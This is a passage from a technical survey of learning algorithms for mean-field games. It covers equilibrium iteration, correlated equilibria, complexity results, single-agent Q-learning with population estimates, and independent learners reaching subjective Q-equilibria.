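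Iteration from the lowest belief never goes down, because the first response cannot be below that belief and a higher belief produces a response at least as high. The sequence is bounded above, so it converges, and under suitable continuity its limit is an equilibrium. This is the lowest equilibrium, because the starting belief is at or below every equilibrium and each round preserves this order, since an equilibrium is its own response. Iteration from the highest belief reaches the highest equilibrium in the same way. The bank therefore has no equilibrium with fewer than 30% or more than 60% of depositors withdrawing. It does have one in between, at exactly 50%, where some depositors are indifferent, but neither sequence converges to it. If the two sequences have the same limit, the equilibrium is unique.

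*A new probabilistic approach for mean field games of optimal stopping* (Cosso, D'Andolfi and Dumitrescu, 2026) applies this reasoning to continuous-time games in which each player chooses when to leave. Such games may have no equilibrium if every player must pick a definite rule for when to leave, so players can randomise. A strategy gives the probability that the player is still in the game at each time, given what has happened so far. This probability starts at 1 and falls to 0. Tarski's fixed-point theorem for order-preserving maps gives a lowest and a highest equilibrium, and iterative learning schemes converge to each of them.

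The two-road game has the opposite order, since a higher belief about traffic on A makes A less attractive, and plain iteration cycles there.

### Noise that removes equilibria

Common noise can remove surplus equilibria, which *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* mentions as an alternative to giving players a signal. Suppose everyone starts at position 0 and wants to finish at 2 if the crowd's average ends up to the right of 0, and at −2 if it ends up to the left. Each player minimizes half the sum of the squared distance it moves and the squared distance by which it misses the target. If the crowd is certain to end up on the right, the best move is 1 to the right. If everyone makes that move, the crowd ends up on the right, so this is an equilibrium. By symmetry, everyone moving 1 to the left is also an equilibrium.

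If a random shock, normally distributed with standard deviation ε, pushes everyone by the same amount after they have moved, the best move is 2P − 1, where P is the probability that the crowd ends up on the right. P is a smooth function of the crowd's average move, so the best move no longer jumps. When ε is above about 0.8, the only equilibrium is to stay at 0, and plain iteration converges to it. When ε is 0.5, there are still equilibria near 0.94 and −0.94.

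In this example players move once, so removing the extra equilibria takes a large shock. In continuous time the noise keeps arriving and players keep adjusting, and even a small amount of noise restores uniqueness in suitable linear-quadratic games. In these games, positions change linearly with players' actions, the costs of effort and of missing a target are quadratic, and the crowd matters only through its average. François Delarue and Athanasios Vasileiadis showed in 2021 that the same noise also makes fictitious play converge in a model of this kind, without a potential or monotonicity. Players learn how the crowd's average responds to the noise, so they must all observe the noise. They learn the equilibrium of the noisy game, so the noise introduces a bias, as temperature does. The result relies on the crowd's average being a finite list of numbers, because finite-dimensional noise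 can push such a list in every direction but cannot do the same for a general distribution, which has infinitely many dimensions.

### What learners with low regret reach

Another response to non-convergence is to ask what learning does achieve in every game. The answer involves a mediator. Muller, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*, use the following set-up. The mediator draws a strategy distribution ν from a publicly known lottery ρ, and then privately recommends to each player a strategy π drawn from ν. Let μ(ν) be the flow that ν produces. The lottery is a coarse correlated equilibrium if

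E[J(π, μ(ν))] ≤ E[J(π′, μ(ν))] for every fixed strategy π′,

where the expectation covers both draws. A player must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation, and nobody gains by refusing. In a correlated equilibrium, which is a stricter concept, nobody gains by disobeying even after hearing it. Every mean-field equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the lottery has only one outcome.

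In rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −2, a lottery can be a coarse correlated equilibrium without being a correlated equilibrium. The mediator picks one of the three actions with equal probability and tells the whole population to play it. Everyone ties and gets 0. A player who instead commits in advance to one action, such as rock, is equally likely to tie, win or lose, and averages −1/3, so the lottery is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who hears "rock" knows that everyone else will play rock and can win with paper, so it is not a correlated equilibrium. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* proves more generally that if the mediator draws one strategy, possibly randomised, from a finite set and gives it to everybody, the lottery is a correlated equilibrium only if each strategy the mediator might draw is a mean-field equilibrium.

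If the population has used strategy distributions ν₁, …, ν_T in T rounds and the mediator picks one of these rounds at random, the most that a player can gain by refusing the mediator is exactly the average regret over the T rounds. So if average regret tends to zero, the history of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This happens under online mirror descent and a modified form of fictitious play, even without monotonicity.

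How much this restricts play depends on the game. In the two-road game, a coarse correlated equilibrium must satisfy two conditions on the random share m, so that no driver gains by switching to always taking A or always taking B. Together they require m to have an average of 0.65 and zero variance, so only the mean-field equilibrium qualifies. In rock-paper-scissors, however, even the endless cycle of fictitious play meets this standard. A player in such a game learns a distribution over flows, and the player's belief about the next round need not settle.

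A large finite population can use the same lottery. With N players, a player can gain at most on the order of 1/√N by refusing to follow the mediator if the mediator chooses from finitely many strategy distributions or if the population does not affect transitions. Otherwise, the proven bound is of order N^(−1/4), and it is an open question whether the gain ever shrinks this slowly.

A game may have too many coarse correlated equilibria for them to predict much. Campi, Cannerozzi and Tzouanas (2026), in *Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, point out that a game with a unique mean-field equilibrium can have infinitely many coarse correlated equilibria, and that some games have them without having any mean-field equilibrium. They let the mediator choose the best one by a criterion of its own, such as total emissions. The problem becomes a linear programme whose unknown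 is a lottery over complete descriptions of how a population spends its time across states and actions. Each possible deviation adds one linear inequality. The lotteries that satisfy all these inequalities form a compact convex set, so a best one exists.

Their learning algorithm penalizes regret. In each round, it changes the lottery to improve the mediator's criterion minus a weight times the regret, then raises the weight if regret is still positive. After n rounds, the error of the averaged lotteries falls like 1/√n. The proof assumes that the best deviation is always unique, but it does not need monotonicity.

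Muller and colleagues also have a method that ends at a true equilibrium. Mean-Field PSRO, short for Policy Space Response Oracles, keeps a list of strategies. It finds an equilibrium of the restricted game, in which players may use only the strategies on the list, then computes a best response to it in the full game and adds this to the list. If the best response is already there, the algorithm has found an equilibrium of the full game. Provided that costs vary continuously with the population and transitions do not depend on it, the algorithm must eventually stop, because there are finitely many strategies without randomisation. But their number grows exponentially with the number of states. The guarantee also assumes that the algorithm finds an equilibrium of the restricted game every time, which is an optimisation problem that may have many local minima.

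### How hard the general problem is

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, show why no method above finds equilibria quickly in every game. Their results use PPAD, a complexity class of search problems that always have a solution, though nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. One example is finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in the class and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in the class. Most complexity theorists believe no such algorithm exists.

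Yardim and colleagues prove that three problems are PPAD-complete:

- **Finding a stable distribution.** Everyone uses one given strategy, transitions depend on the population, and the task is to find a distribution that approximately reproduces itself. Nobody optimises anything.
- **Finding an approximate equilibrium of a game with two time steps.** The population affects rewards but not transitions.
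- **The same task with rewards that are linear in the distribution.** Here the required accuracy is part of the problem, so an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially as the tolerance shrinks may still exist.

The proof for linear rewards turns any two-player game into a mean-field game. Half the population starts in one state and plays as the first player, and the other half starts in another state and plays as the second. In the first step, each member chooses one of its player's actions by moving to the state that represents it. In the second step, the member receives that action's expected payoff against the other half. An equilibrium of the mean-field game is an equilibrium of the two-player game. The same construction turns Shapley's three-action game into a mean-field game with eight states, in which fictitious play cycles as it does with two players.

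These results imply that a fast algorithm for all mean-field games would be a breakthrough well beyond this subject. They are worst-case results, so they do not show that a typical game is hard, and they do not apply to monotone games.

Their other results concern how well the mean-field equilibrium describes a finite population. Let L be the largest factor by which one time step can increase the distance between two population distributions under the same strategy. If everyone in an N-player game with H time steps uses the mean-field equilibrium, the most that one player can gain by deviating is of order

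H²(1 − Lᴴ) / ((1 − L)√N).

The bound grows like H²/√N when L is below 1, is H³/√N when L equals 1, and grows exponentially with H when L is above 1.

A game with six states and two actions shows that the exponential growth can occur. The population starts evenly divided between left and right, and in the mean-field equilibrium it returns to an even split every second step. In a finite population, chance upsets the balance, and the transitions multiply a small imbalance by about five every two steps. A million players typically miss an even split by about 0.0005, which grows to a complete imbalance within about ten steps. From then on, they follow a strategy designed for a balanced crowd while nearly all of them are on the same side. Delaying this by two steps requires 25 times as many players. Yardim and colleagues prove that in a game of H steps, unless N is at least of order 2ᴴ (about a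 quadrillion for 50 steps), a player can gain an amount proportional to H, or a fixed amount per step, by switching strategy.

In games that never end, where players discount the future by a factor γ per step, the error can fall as slowly as N^(−log₂(1/γ)) as the number of players N grows. With γ = 0.9, halving the error takes about 96 times as many players, compared with four times as many at the usual rate of 1/√N. This slowdown does not occur if transitions do not depend on the population, because one time step then never increases the distance between two distributions.

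### Minimising the gap directly

Fictitious play and its relatives imitate players who respond to a crowd. An analyst who only wants the equilibrium can instead treat the distance from equilibrium as a function to minimise. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, derive this approach from the control problem of a single player. Let dₙ(x, a) be the probability that the player is in state x and takes action a at time n. Let vₙ(x) be any guess at the lowest remaining cost that never exceeds what an action costs now plus the guess for the next state. The slack of an action is the amount by which the guess falls short:

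zₙ(x, a) = c(x, a, μₙ) + Σ p(x′ | x, a, μₙ) vₙ₊₁(x′) − vₙ(x), summed over x′.

After the final step, v is zero. For any behaviour d that obeys the transition rule,

expected cost of d − Σ μ₀(x) v₀(x) = Σ dₙ(x, a) zₙ(x, a).

d and z are never negative, so if the right-hand side is zero, the player takes only actions with no slack and its behaviour is optimal. In a mean-field game, d must also produce the flow μ that determines the costs. The right-hand side is then the exploitability if v is the best possible guess.

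Xin Guo, Anran Hu and Junzi Zhang, three of the four people who developed GMF-Q, built MF-OMO on this idea in 2022. It adds up the violations of all these conditions and minimises the total, which is zero exactly at the equilibria. It needs neither a contraction nor monotonicity, and it can find equilibria that other methods miss. In the messaging game, if a share m of at most 1/2 uses service A, exploitability is m(1 − 2m). Exploitability is symmetric around 1/2, with peaks at 1/4 and 3/4. Descent from a share below 1/4 leads to everyone on B, from a share above 3/4 to everyone on A, and from anywhere in between to the even split. Starting from different shares can therefore lead to all three equilibria.

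However, descent can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. Suppose road B is always faster than A, but only by a minute when 60% of drivers take A, and by much more when 50% or 70% do. Exploitability then has a local minimum near 60%, although the only equilibrium has everyone on B. Yardim and colleagues note that MF-OMO's convergence guarantee applies only when the search starts close enough to a solution. If rewards are linear and the population does not affect transitions, MF-OMO reduces the game to finitely many linear programmes, which guarantees an answer in finite time. The hardness result for linear rewards suggests that in the worst case the number of programmes, or the time to search through them, grows faster than any polynomial. Wherever the search stops, the analyst can check whether the result is an equilibrium by computing its exploitability.

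## Estimating the population from one player's own experience, from 2019

In all the learning rules described so far, the player knows the flow that the population produced in each round. In experiments, a program calculates this flow from the rules of the game or by simulating the crowd. Drivers in a real city know only which road they took and how long the trip lasted, so they would have to estimate the flow from samples.

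Arman Kizilkale and Peter Caines studied an early version of this problem in *Mean Field Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2013). Each player watches a small random sample of the others and estimates the population's parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed behaviour most probable. Later work examines whether a player can learn the mean field without watching anyone else.

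Most of this later work concerns games that never end, in which players discount future costs by a factor γ per step and the mean field is a constant distribution μ. In equilibrium, the strategy π is a best response to μ, and μ stays the same when everyone uses π. *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems* (Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière, 2020) describes this as the problem of a player who joins a crowd that has already settled down.

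### One player as a sample of the population

If all players use the same strategy and chance affects each of them independently, each player's state is a random draw from the mean field. A player who records its own states over time collects many such draws, provided the process mixes, meaning that the influence of the current state on later ones dies out.

In the two-road game, the state is the road a driver takes. If drivers take road A with probability 0.65 each morning, each of them can estimate the share of traffic on A from a record of their own trips. The typical error is about 0.05 after 100 days and 0.005 after 10,000. If drivers reconsider only one morning in ten and otherwise stay on the same road, they need 19 times as many days for the same accuracy, because most trips repeat the previous day's choice.

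The method fails if the other players don't behave like the player. In the city where 65% of drivers always take A and the rest always take B, each driver would conclude from their diary that all the traffic is on the road they take.

### Two updates after every step

Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière built a learning algorithm on this idea. The player keeps a table Q(x, a) of expected future costs and an estimate μ̂ of the population. Each step of the game has four parts:

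1. In state x, choose an action a, usually the one with the lowest Q(x, a) but sometimes another, so that no action goes untried.
2. Observe the new state x′ and the cost c(x, a, μ̂).
3. Move the population estimate towards the new state: μ̂ ← μ̂ + ρ_μ (δ − μ̂), where δ is the distribution with all its weight on x′.
4. Move the action's value towards the latest evidence: Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + ρ_Q [c(x, a, μ̂) + γ min Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a)], with the minimum taken over a′.

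With a step size of ρ_μ = 1/n, part 3 is the averaging rule of fictitious play, applied to the player's own states instead of other people's actions. Suppose a driver knows how travel times depend on traffic, always takes the road that looks faster, and starts on B. The driver's estimates of the share on A then follow the same sequence as the beliefs of the city's drivers under fictitious play. They approach 0.65 even though the driver never looks at the traffic.

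In part 2, the cost and the new state are those that would occur if the population were distributed as μ̂, which may differ from the real population. The player therefore needs a formula for how costs and transitions depend on the population, or a simulator that accepts μ̂ as an input, which is a strong requirement. Benjamin and Abate (2026), in *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation*, object that such methods are inherently centralised, even when their developers describe them as needing no outside source of information.

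### Slow and fast population estimates

The algorithm's result depends on which of the two estimates changes faster. If the population estimate μ̂ changes slowly, the action values have time to approach the costs of a best response to it. Meanwhile, μ̂ drifts towards the distribution that this best response produces, and it can stop only where it matches that distribution, which is at an equilibrium. In the two-road game, the drift follows the best-response dynamic, which leads to 0.65.

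A fast population estimate instead settles on the distribution produced by the current strategy before the strategy has time to change, so the player judges each strategy by the crowd that would result if everyone used it. A driver who always takes A sees only A in the diary, concludes that everyone else takes A too, and expects a one-hour trip. By this standard, the best strategy is to take A with probability 0.325, because the average trip is shortest when that share of drivers takes A. This strategy solves the cooperative problem, called mean-field control, which is to minimise J(π, M(π)), whereas an equilibrium strategy minimises cost against a fixed crowd.

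The 2020 paper presented this as one algorithm that solves either problem, depending on the two step sizes. Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control*, proved convergence but found that changing the step sizes is not enough for the cooperative version. Q-learning compares single actions rather than whole strategies. To value action a in state x cooperatively, the player must know the population distribution that would result if everyone took a in x and otherwise followed the current strategy. The equilibrium version needs only one distribution, but the cooperative version keeps a separate distribution, and simulates a separate path, for every state-action pair, which means 100 distributions for ten states and ten actions.

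The proof relies on a general theory of two-speed learning that Vivek Borkar published in 1997, in which the faster quantity treats the slower one as constant and the slower one treats the faster one as already settled. To separate the speeds, the step sizes shrink at different rates:

ρ_Q = 1/(1 + v)^ω and ρ_μ = 1/(1 + v)^ω′,

where v counts the visits to the current pair of state and action, and ω′ is larger than ω when the aim is an equilibrium. With exponents of 0.6 and 0.9, for example, the values move about 16 times as fast as the population estimate after 10,000 visits. Angiuli and colleagues first prove convergence for an idealised version that updates every pair at once using exact averages, then replace the averages with samples, and finally update only the pair that the player has just visited. The accuracy of the limit depends on how much the player smooths its choice of action.

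*Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics* (2021) extends the two-speed method to games with a final time and to costs that depend on the distribution of actions. One of its examples is traders selling large holdings.

### One player learning online

The two-speed proof gives no rate of convergence. *A Single Online Agent Can Efficiently Learn Mean Field Games* (Zhang, Chen and Di, 2024) gives one for QM iteration, where Q stands for the action values and M for the population estimate. The method updates both at similar speeds, and it works in rounds to keep the updates from interfering with each other. Throughout a round, the player calculates rewards from the population estimate it had at the start, while it forms a new one.

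In the off-policy version, the player keeps the same strategy for the whole round while learning a best response to use in the next, so the new population estimate describes the old strategy. In the on-policy version, the player changes its strategy as it learns, so the estimate at the end of the round describes the new response. This version chooses actions with a softmax, so it finds the equilibrium of a regularised game.

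The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- Exact plain iteration is a contraction that multiplies the error in the distribution by at most 1 − δ per round.
- The process mixes at a uniform rate, and the player visits every pair of state and action with at least some probability λ in the long run.
- Behaviour changes smoothly with the action values.

To bring the typical distance from the equilibrium distribution down to ε, the player then needs about log(1/ε)/δ rounds, each with a number of steps of order

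C log(1/ε)/(δ²ε²).

One more decimal place of accuracy therefore takes roughly 100 times as many steps. The constant C can be very large because it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which increases 100,000-fold when γ goes from 0.9 to 0.99. It also contains the number of pairs divided by λ². Since λ is at most one divided by the number of pairs, this factor is at least the cube of that number.

The assumptions are also more restrictive than they look. In the off-policy version, the player picks one best action in each state, so its strategies come from a finite list. By Cui and Koeppl's argument, plain iteration is then a contraction only if every belief leads to the same distribution, which leaves nothing to learn about the crowd. The on-policy version limits how strongly the strategy may respond to the action values. With ten states, ten actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the action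 probabilities in a state could differ by at most 0.005 in total between any two possible sets of action values, so play would hardly respond to rewards.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on two traffic games. In one, cars on a ring road with 50 positions chose among 50 speeds and slowed down where traffic was dense. In the other, drivers travelled through a standard model of the Sioux Falls road network, with 24 junctions and 74 one-way links. Over ten runs, both versions came on average about as close to equilibrium as plain iteration with full knowledge of the game. The exploitability figures in these tests measure the distance between two tables of action values, not how much better a player could do by changing strategy.

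### Games that reward following the crowd

A contraction has only one equilibrium, which excludes games such as the choice between two messaging services. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Herding Mean Field Games*, found a class of games in which one player can learn even when there are several equilibria. Let V(π, μ) be the average reward per step from using π against μ, and let M(π) now be the constant distribution that arises when everyone uses π. A game is κ-herding if, for some constant ρ and all strategies π and π′,

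V(π, M(π)) − V(π′, M(π′)) ≤ ρ [V(π, M(π)) − V(π′, M(π))] + κ‖π − π′‖.

The left side is what everyone gains if the whole population uses π instead of π′. The bracket is what a single player gains by using π instead of π′ when the crowd uses π. In a fully herding game, κ is zero, so if π is better than π′ for the whole population, it is also better for each player once the others have adopted it. The cooperative optimum of such a game is therefore an equilibrium.

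For neighbouring strategies, the condition with κ = 0 implies that the gradient of the collective reward equals ρ times the gradient of the individual's reward against a fixed crowd. A player who improves its own reward in small steps therefore also increases the collective reward, which serves as a potential. The messaging game has this property with ρ = 2. The two-road game does not, because when the share of drivers on A is between 0.325 and 0.65, drivers still gain by moving to A while the average trip gets longer.

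The algorithm updates the player's strategy, values and population estimate after every step instead of in rounds, using smoothed averages of recent evidence to reduce noise. All the step sizes shrink like 1/√k after k steps and differ only by constant factors, with the strategy moving slowest. In a fully herding game, the best strategy found so far has an exploitability of order k^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, so reaching an accuracy of ε takes about 1/ε⁴ steps. Every game with smooth rewards and transitions is κ-herding for some κ, but unless the game is fully herding, an error of order √κ remains, which may be too large for the result to be useful.

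This guarantee has two weaknesses. It applies to the best strategy so far, which the player cannot identify without measuring exploitability. Also, the step from a small gradient to small exploitability relies on an assumption that the algorithm's own strategies violate. The algorithm computes action probabilities by applying a softmax to a table of weights, and the assumption requires every change in the weights to change the strategy measurably. But adding the same number to all the weights in one state leaves the strategy unchanged. Zeng and colleagues point out that games with discounted rewards do not need the assumption if players explore enough, though the player would then have to follow two paths instead of one. The bound on the gradient does not depend on the assumption.

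### Many players learning at once

In the methods above, the crowd exists only in the player's estimate. Yardim, Cayci and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games*, let N players learn together in the real game. Each one observes only its own states, actions and rewards. The rewards already reflect what the other players are doing, so nobody needs to estimate the mean field or to know how it affects rewards. Learning proceeds in epochs:

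1. All players keep their strategies fixed and play for a while, so that the population settles.
2. Each player uses its latest transition to update its action values, then waits again before the next update. The waiting makes successive observations nearly independent.
3. After many such updates, every player changes its strategy once. The new strategy maximises the estimated value plus a bonus for randomising, minus a penalty for moving far from the old strategy.

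If a central controller gives everyone the strategy learned by one player, then after about 1/ε² steps the expected distance from the equilibrium strategy is at most ε plus an error of order 1/√N. More data cannot remove the 1/√N error, because a finite population of N players always fluctuates around the mean field.

Without a controller, each player learns from its own random experiences, so their strategies drift apart. The population then no longer matches the one that any single strategy would produce, which biases everyone's estimates. To keep the drift small, players need more data per epoch, and the total rises to 1/ε^(2+a) steps, where a depends on the game and is zero if the game is smooth enough. Yardim and colleagues suggest that the increase may come from their method of proof. Their bound was the first on how much data independent learners need in a mean-field game.

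Both results assume that the population settles to a unique distribution under any fixed strategy, that players keep trying all actions, and that the bonus for randomising is large enough to make the updates a contraction. Because of this bonus, the players learn the equilibrium of a regularised game.

The table compares the guarantees, leaving out logarithms and constants.

| Method | Crowd that determines rewards | Main condition | Meaning of ε | Steps needed |
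|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-speed Q-learning | Player's estimate | Population estimate slower than values | – | No rate |
| QM iteration | Player's estimate | Contraction | Distance from equilibrium distribution | 1/ε² |
| Herding algorithm | Player's estimate | κ = 0 | Exploitability and error in the population estimate | 1/ε⁴ |
| N players with a controller | Real players | Contraction through regularisation | Distance from regularised equilibrium strategy, beyond an error of order 1/√N | 1/ε² |
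| N independent players | Real players | Contraction through regularisation | Same as above | 1/ε^(2+a) |

The exponents are lower partly because solving the regularised game is easier than solving the original. Zeng and colleagues calculate that solving the original game by weakening the regularisation would double the exponent, from 1/ε² to 1/ε⁴. This calculation is hypothetical, because the contraction fails when the regularisation becomes weak.

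### How much data large games require

All these methods store a value for every pair of state and action. In large games, a learner has to generalise instead, by choosing a model of the game from a class of candidates. In 2024, Jiawei Huang, Niao He and Andreas Krause proved that if the class contains the true model and the models vary smoothly with the population, finding an equilibrium needs no more data than solving a logarithmic number of single-player learning problems. This is compatible with the hardness results of Yardim, Goldman and He, which concern computing time, because a player with enough data to identify the game may still be unable to calculate its equilibrium quickly.

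*Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (Makkar, Unger and colleagues, 2026) reduces how much a player has to learn about the population. Often a player needs only a short summary of the joint distribution of states and actions. For instance, a driver needs to know the traffic on each road, not where each car started. The paper assumes that rewards and transitions depend on the population only through d numbers, each the population average of some feature of a player's state and action. The learner doesn't know the features and has to find them from N recorded episodes. Each episode contains one player's path and, for every time step, the states and actions of a small random sample of K players.

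The algorithm keeps every candidate model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. For each strategy, it calculates the highest reward a player could get by deviating under any of these models and subtracts the lowest reward for conforming under any of them. It then selects the strategy with the smallest difference. If the true model is among those kept, this difference is an upper bound on the strategy's exploitability.

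For a fixed number of time steps, the exploitability of the chosen strategy is at most of order

√C (√(log|Θ|/N) + 1/√K),

where |Θ| is the number of candidate models and C measures how well the recorded data cover play at equilibrium and possible deviations from it. The number of states does not appear explicitly, but C may be large or infinite. The term 1/√K remains however many episodes there are, because each one shows only K members of the crowd. The theorem also requires that the population never makes an impossible transition possible, although it may change the probabilities of possible ones.

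The full algorithm would take too long to run, so Makkar and colleagues tested only the idea of learning a summary. In their game, players travel from one of five origins to one of five destinations through two layers of four junctions each. There are 400 combinations of trip and route but only 56 road segments, and players' rewards depend on the traffic on the three segments they use. The researchers trained neural networks of equal size to predict rewards from up to 200,000 records, each with up to 1,024 sampled players, and then solved the game that each network learned.

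With the most data, a network that learned features before averaging over the sampled players led to lower exploitability than one that averaged the raw descriptions. The raw averages show the traffic between the two layers of junctions but not the traffic on the 40 outer segments. The network that learned features also did better on average than one that received the full distribution over all 400 combinations, and it came close to networks that received the true traffic on each segment. With only one sampled player per record, learning features first had no advantage because there was nothing to average. The game has a single time step, so the experiment does not test whether the method can learn how the crowd moves.

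### Players who pool their counts

A player's diary describes the long-run distribution, which is of little use when the crowd keeps shifting or common noise pushes everyone at once. The best action then depends on where the crowd is now. Benjamin and Abate let players estimate this from what they can see nearby and from messages. When players can see everyone in some states and nobody in the others, the estimate takes three steps:

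1. Each player counts the players in every visible state and marks the other states as unknown.
2. Players send their counts to neighbours, who fill in their own unknown states. They can repeat this for several rounds.
3. Each player divides the counts by N, which everyone knows, and spreads the uncounted players evenly over the states that are still unknown.

Suppose there are 100 players and ten states. One player sees three states, which hold 20, 10 and 0 players. On its own, it would assign the remaining 70 players evenly to the other seven states, ten to each. If a neighbour reports 40 players in a fourth state and 5 in a fifth, only 25 are left, and the player assigns five to each of the last five states. Players exchange only the counts, not their completed estimates, so one player's guesses don't spread through the network as if they were observed counts.

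This version preserves anonymity, because a count does not reveal who is in a state. If players instead see particular individuals, two neighbours might both count the same person, so their messages must identify every player counted. A partial count may also miss players in a state, so the algorithm spreads the uncounted players over all states.

Players also share strategies. Each player tests its latest strategy for a number of steps, then broadcasts the strategy and the reward it earned. Neighbours are more likely to adopt strategies with higher rewards. Benjamin and Abate prove that this raises rewards faster, on average, than copying one arbitrary player's strategy to everyone, if the tests rank the strategies correctly and the whole population ends up with the same strategy. They do not bound the error of the population estimates.

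They tested the estimates in two games on a grid, using neural networks that took a player's own state and its estimate of the crowd as inputs. In the first, players earned more by staying together and away from a shark, which moved towards the most crowded position and occasionally took a random step. In the second, players had to push an object to the edge of the grid, and the more players gathered on one side of the object, the more likely it was to move away from that side. Players could see and send messages up to a distance that varied between runs, and they exchanged counts only once per step.

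Rewards were almost the same as when players knew the true distribution, and were slightly lower only in the pushing game when players could see and communicate over the shortest distances. But rewards would also be similar if the strategies made little use of the distribution, so this is weak evidence that the estimates were accurate. In both games, players with a network earned clearly more than players who learned alone.

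Benjamin and Abate judge these games mainly by average reward, because exploitability is not very informative when players need to coordinate. If nobody else is pushing the object, a player gains almost nothing by changing its strategy, so exploitability is low even though everyone is doing badly. Players in these games also have good reason to share what they know. Players who compete for uncrowded positions might prefer to misreport where the crowd is, and the algorithm treats every reported count as correct.

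## Learning from partial or shared signals about the population, from 2022

The players in Benjamin and Abate's experiments tried to reconstruct the whole distribution before they acted, but many real players would act without doing so. When a navigation app colours each road green, amber or red, drivers act on the colour without working out how many cars are on the road. How well they can learn depends on what the app shows and how the other drivers behave.

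### Four views of the population

Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022), in *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, study this problem for a finite number of players who discount future costs. Players see their own actions and costs but not the actions of others, and they do not know the formula for the costs. What they see of the population depends on the observation channel, which can be any of four:

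- the global state, which shows the state of every player by name
- the player's own state and the mean field, which shows how many players are in each state but not which ones
- the player's own state and a compressed mean field, which is one of a fixed number of labels, like the colours in the app
- the player's own state only

A player faces an ordinary decision problem if its current observation contains everything from the past that could help predict future costs and observations. Standard methods such as Q-learning can then find a best response. Suppose the other players use fixed strategies that depend only on their current observations. A player who sees the global state then always faces an ordinary problem. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that a player who sees its own state and the mean field also faces one if all the others use the same strategy. Two situations that look alike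 to this player can differ only in which of the others is in which state, and swapping players who use the same strategy does not affect how the mean field will move.

If the others behave differently from one another, it matters which player is in which state. In one example, three players move between states 0, 1 and 2. After leaving state 0, the first player always stays put and the second always moves to state 2. The third player is in state 0 and sees one player in each state. If the first player is in state 1 and the second in state 2, neither will move. If the first is in state 2 and the second in state 1, both will be in state 2 at the next step. The third player cannot tell these cases apart from a single look at the mean field, but if it is the same twice in a row, the second player must already have been in state 2. Memory therefore helps, and the problem is not an ordinary one.

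Memory can also be useful when players see only their own state, even if everyone uses the same strategy. In another example, each player moves at every step to the crowd's average state, rounded up, or with a small probability jumps to state 10, the highest. Players are penalized for wrong guesses about the mean field. The average never falls, so a player who was in state 5 before jumping to 10 knows that the average is above 4, but only if they remember the 5.

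Neither difficulty arises in an infinite population without common noise, because a player who knows the flow can predict the mean field without observing it. In a finite population, the mean field fluctuates, and past observations can help a player predict it.

Yongacoglu and colleagues also prove that when players see their own state and the mean field, a game with any number of players has an exact equilibrium in which everyone uses the same memoryless strategy. This equilibrium works from every starting position. The guessing game has no exact equilibrium in memoryless strategies that works from every starting position.

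### What independent learners estimate

Independent learners ignore the other players and treat their own observation as if it were the full state of an ordinary decision problem. While everyone keeps to a fixed strategy that sometimes tries every action, each learner updates two estimates after every step. Suppose it observed y, took action a, paid c and then observed y′:

1. Q(y, a), the cost of taking a and acting as well as possible afterwards, follows the Q-learning rule given earlier.
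2. J(y), the cost of continuing with the current strategy, moves towards c + γJ(y′).

Both estimates converge under all four channels, provided that play can pass from any global state to any other and does not follow a fixed cycle. What they converge to is less obvious. Let P(s | y) be the long-run share of the time that the global state is s, out of all the times the player observes y. The limits are the correct values for an imaginary problem in which the cost of taking a after observing y is

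c̄(y, a) = Σ P(s | y) c(s, a), summed over s,

and in which the chances of the next observation are averages of the same kind. If the player sees the global state, or if it sees the mean field and the others all use the same strategy, the imaginary problem is the real one. Otherwise it usually isn't. The shares P(s | y) can even depend on the player's own strategy, so a player who changes strategy may face a new imaginary problem although nobody else has changed anything.

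Suppose road A alternates between being empty for about three months and full for about three months. A trip on A takes no time when the road is empty and an hour when it is full, while a trip on B always takes 39 minutes. A driver who observes only which road they took yesterday will find that A takes 30 minutes on average and conclude that they can't do better than always taking it. But a driver who also remembered how long yesterday's trip took could use A while it was empty and B while A was full, testing A now and then to see whether it had emptied, and average less than 25 minutes.

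A strategy is a subjective best response, with tolerance ε, if for every observation y the limit of the estimate J(y) is at most ε above the lowest limit of the estimates Q(y, a). If this is true for every player, their strategies form a subjective Q-equilibrium. No player then sees a reason to change, and each can check this from their own records, but they cannot check whether they are in a true equilibrium because that depends on costs and strategies they do not know.

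### Changing strategy only when dissatisfied

Yongacoglu and colleagues show how independent learners can reach a subjective Q-equilibrium without coordinating. Each player has the same finite list of strategies, all of which try every action sometimes, and the list must contain a subjective equilibrium. Play proceeds in long phases:

1. Every player keeps one strategy for the whole phase and estimates Q and J.
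2. A player whose strategy passes the test for a subjective best response keeps it. The test allows a small extra margin for errors in the estimates.
3. A player whose strategy fails the test keeps it with some probability and otherwise draws a new one at random from the list.
4. Everyone discards the old estimates and starts again.

This is a form of satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting a result that is good enough. If the estimates are exact, play stops changing once it reaches a subjective equilibrium. The remaining step is to show that play can reach one from any starting point when only dissatisfied players change strategy.

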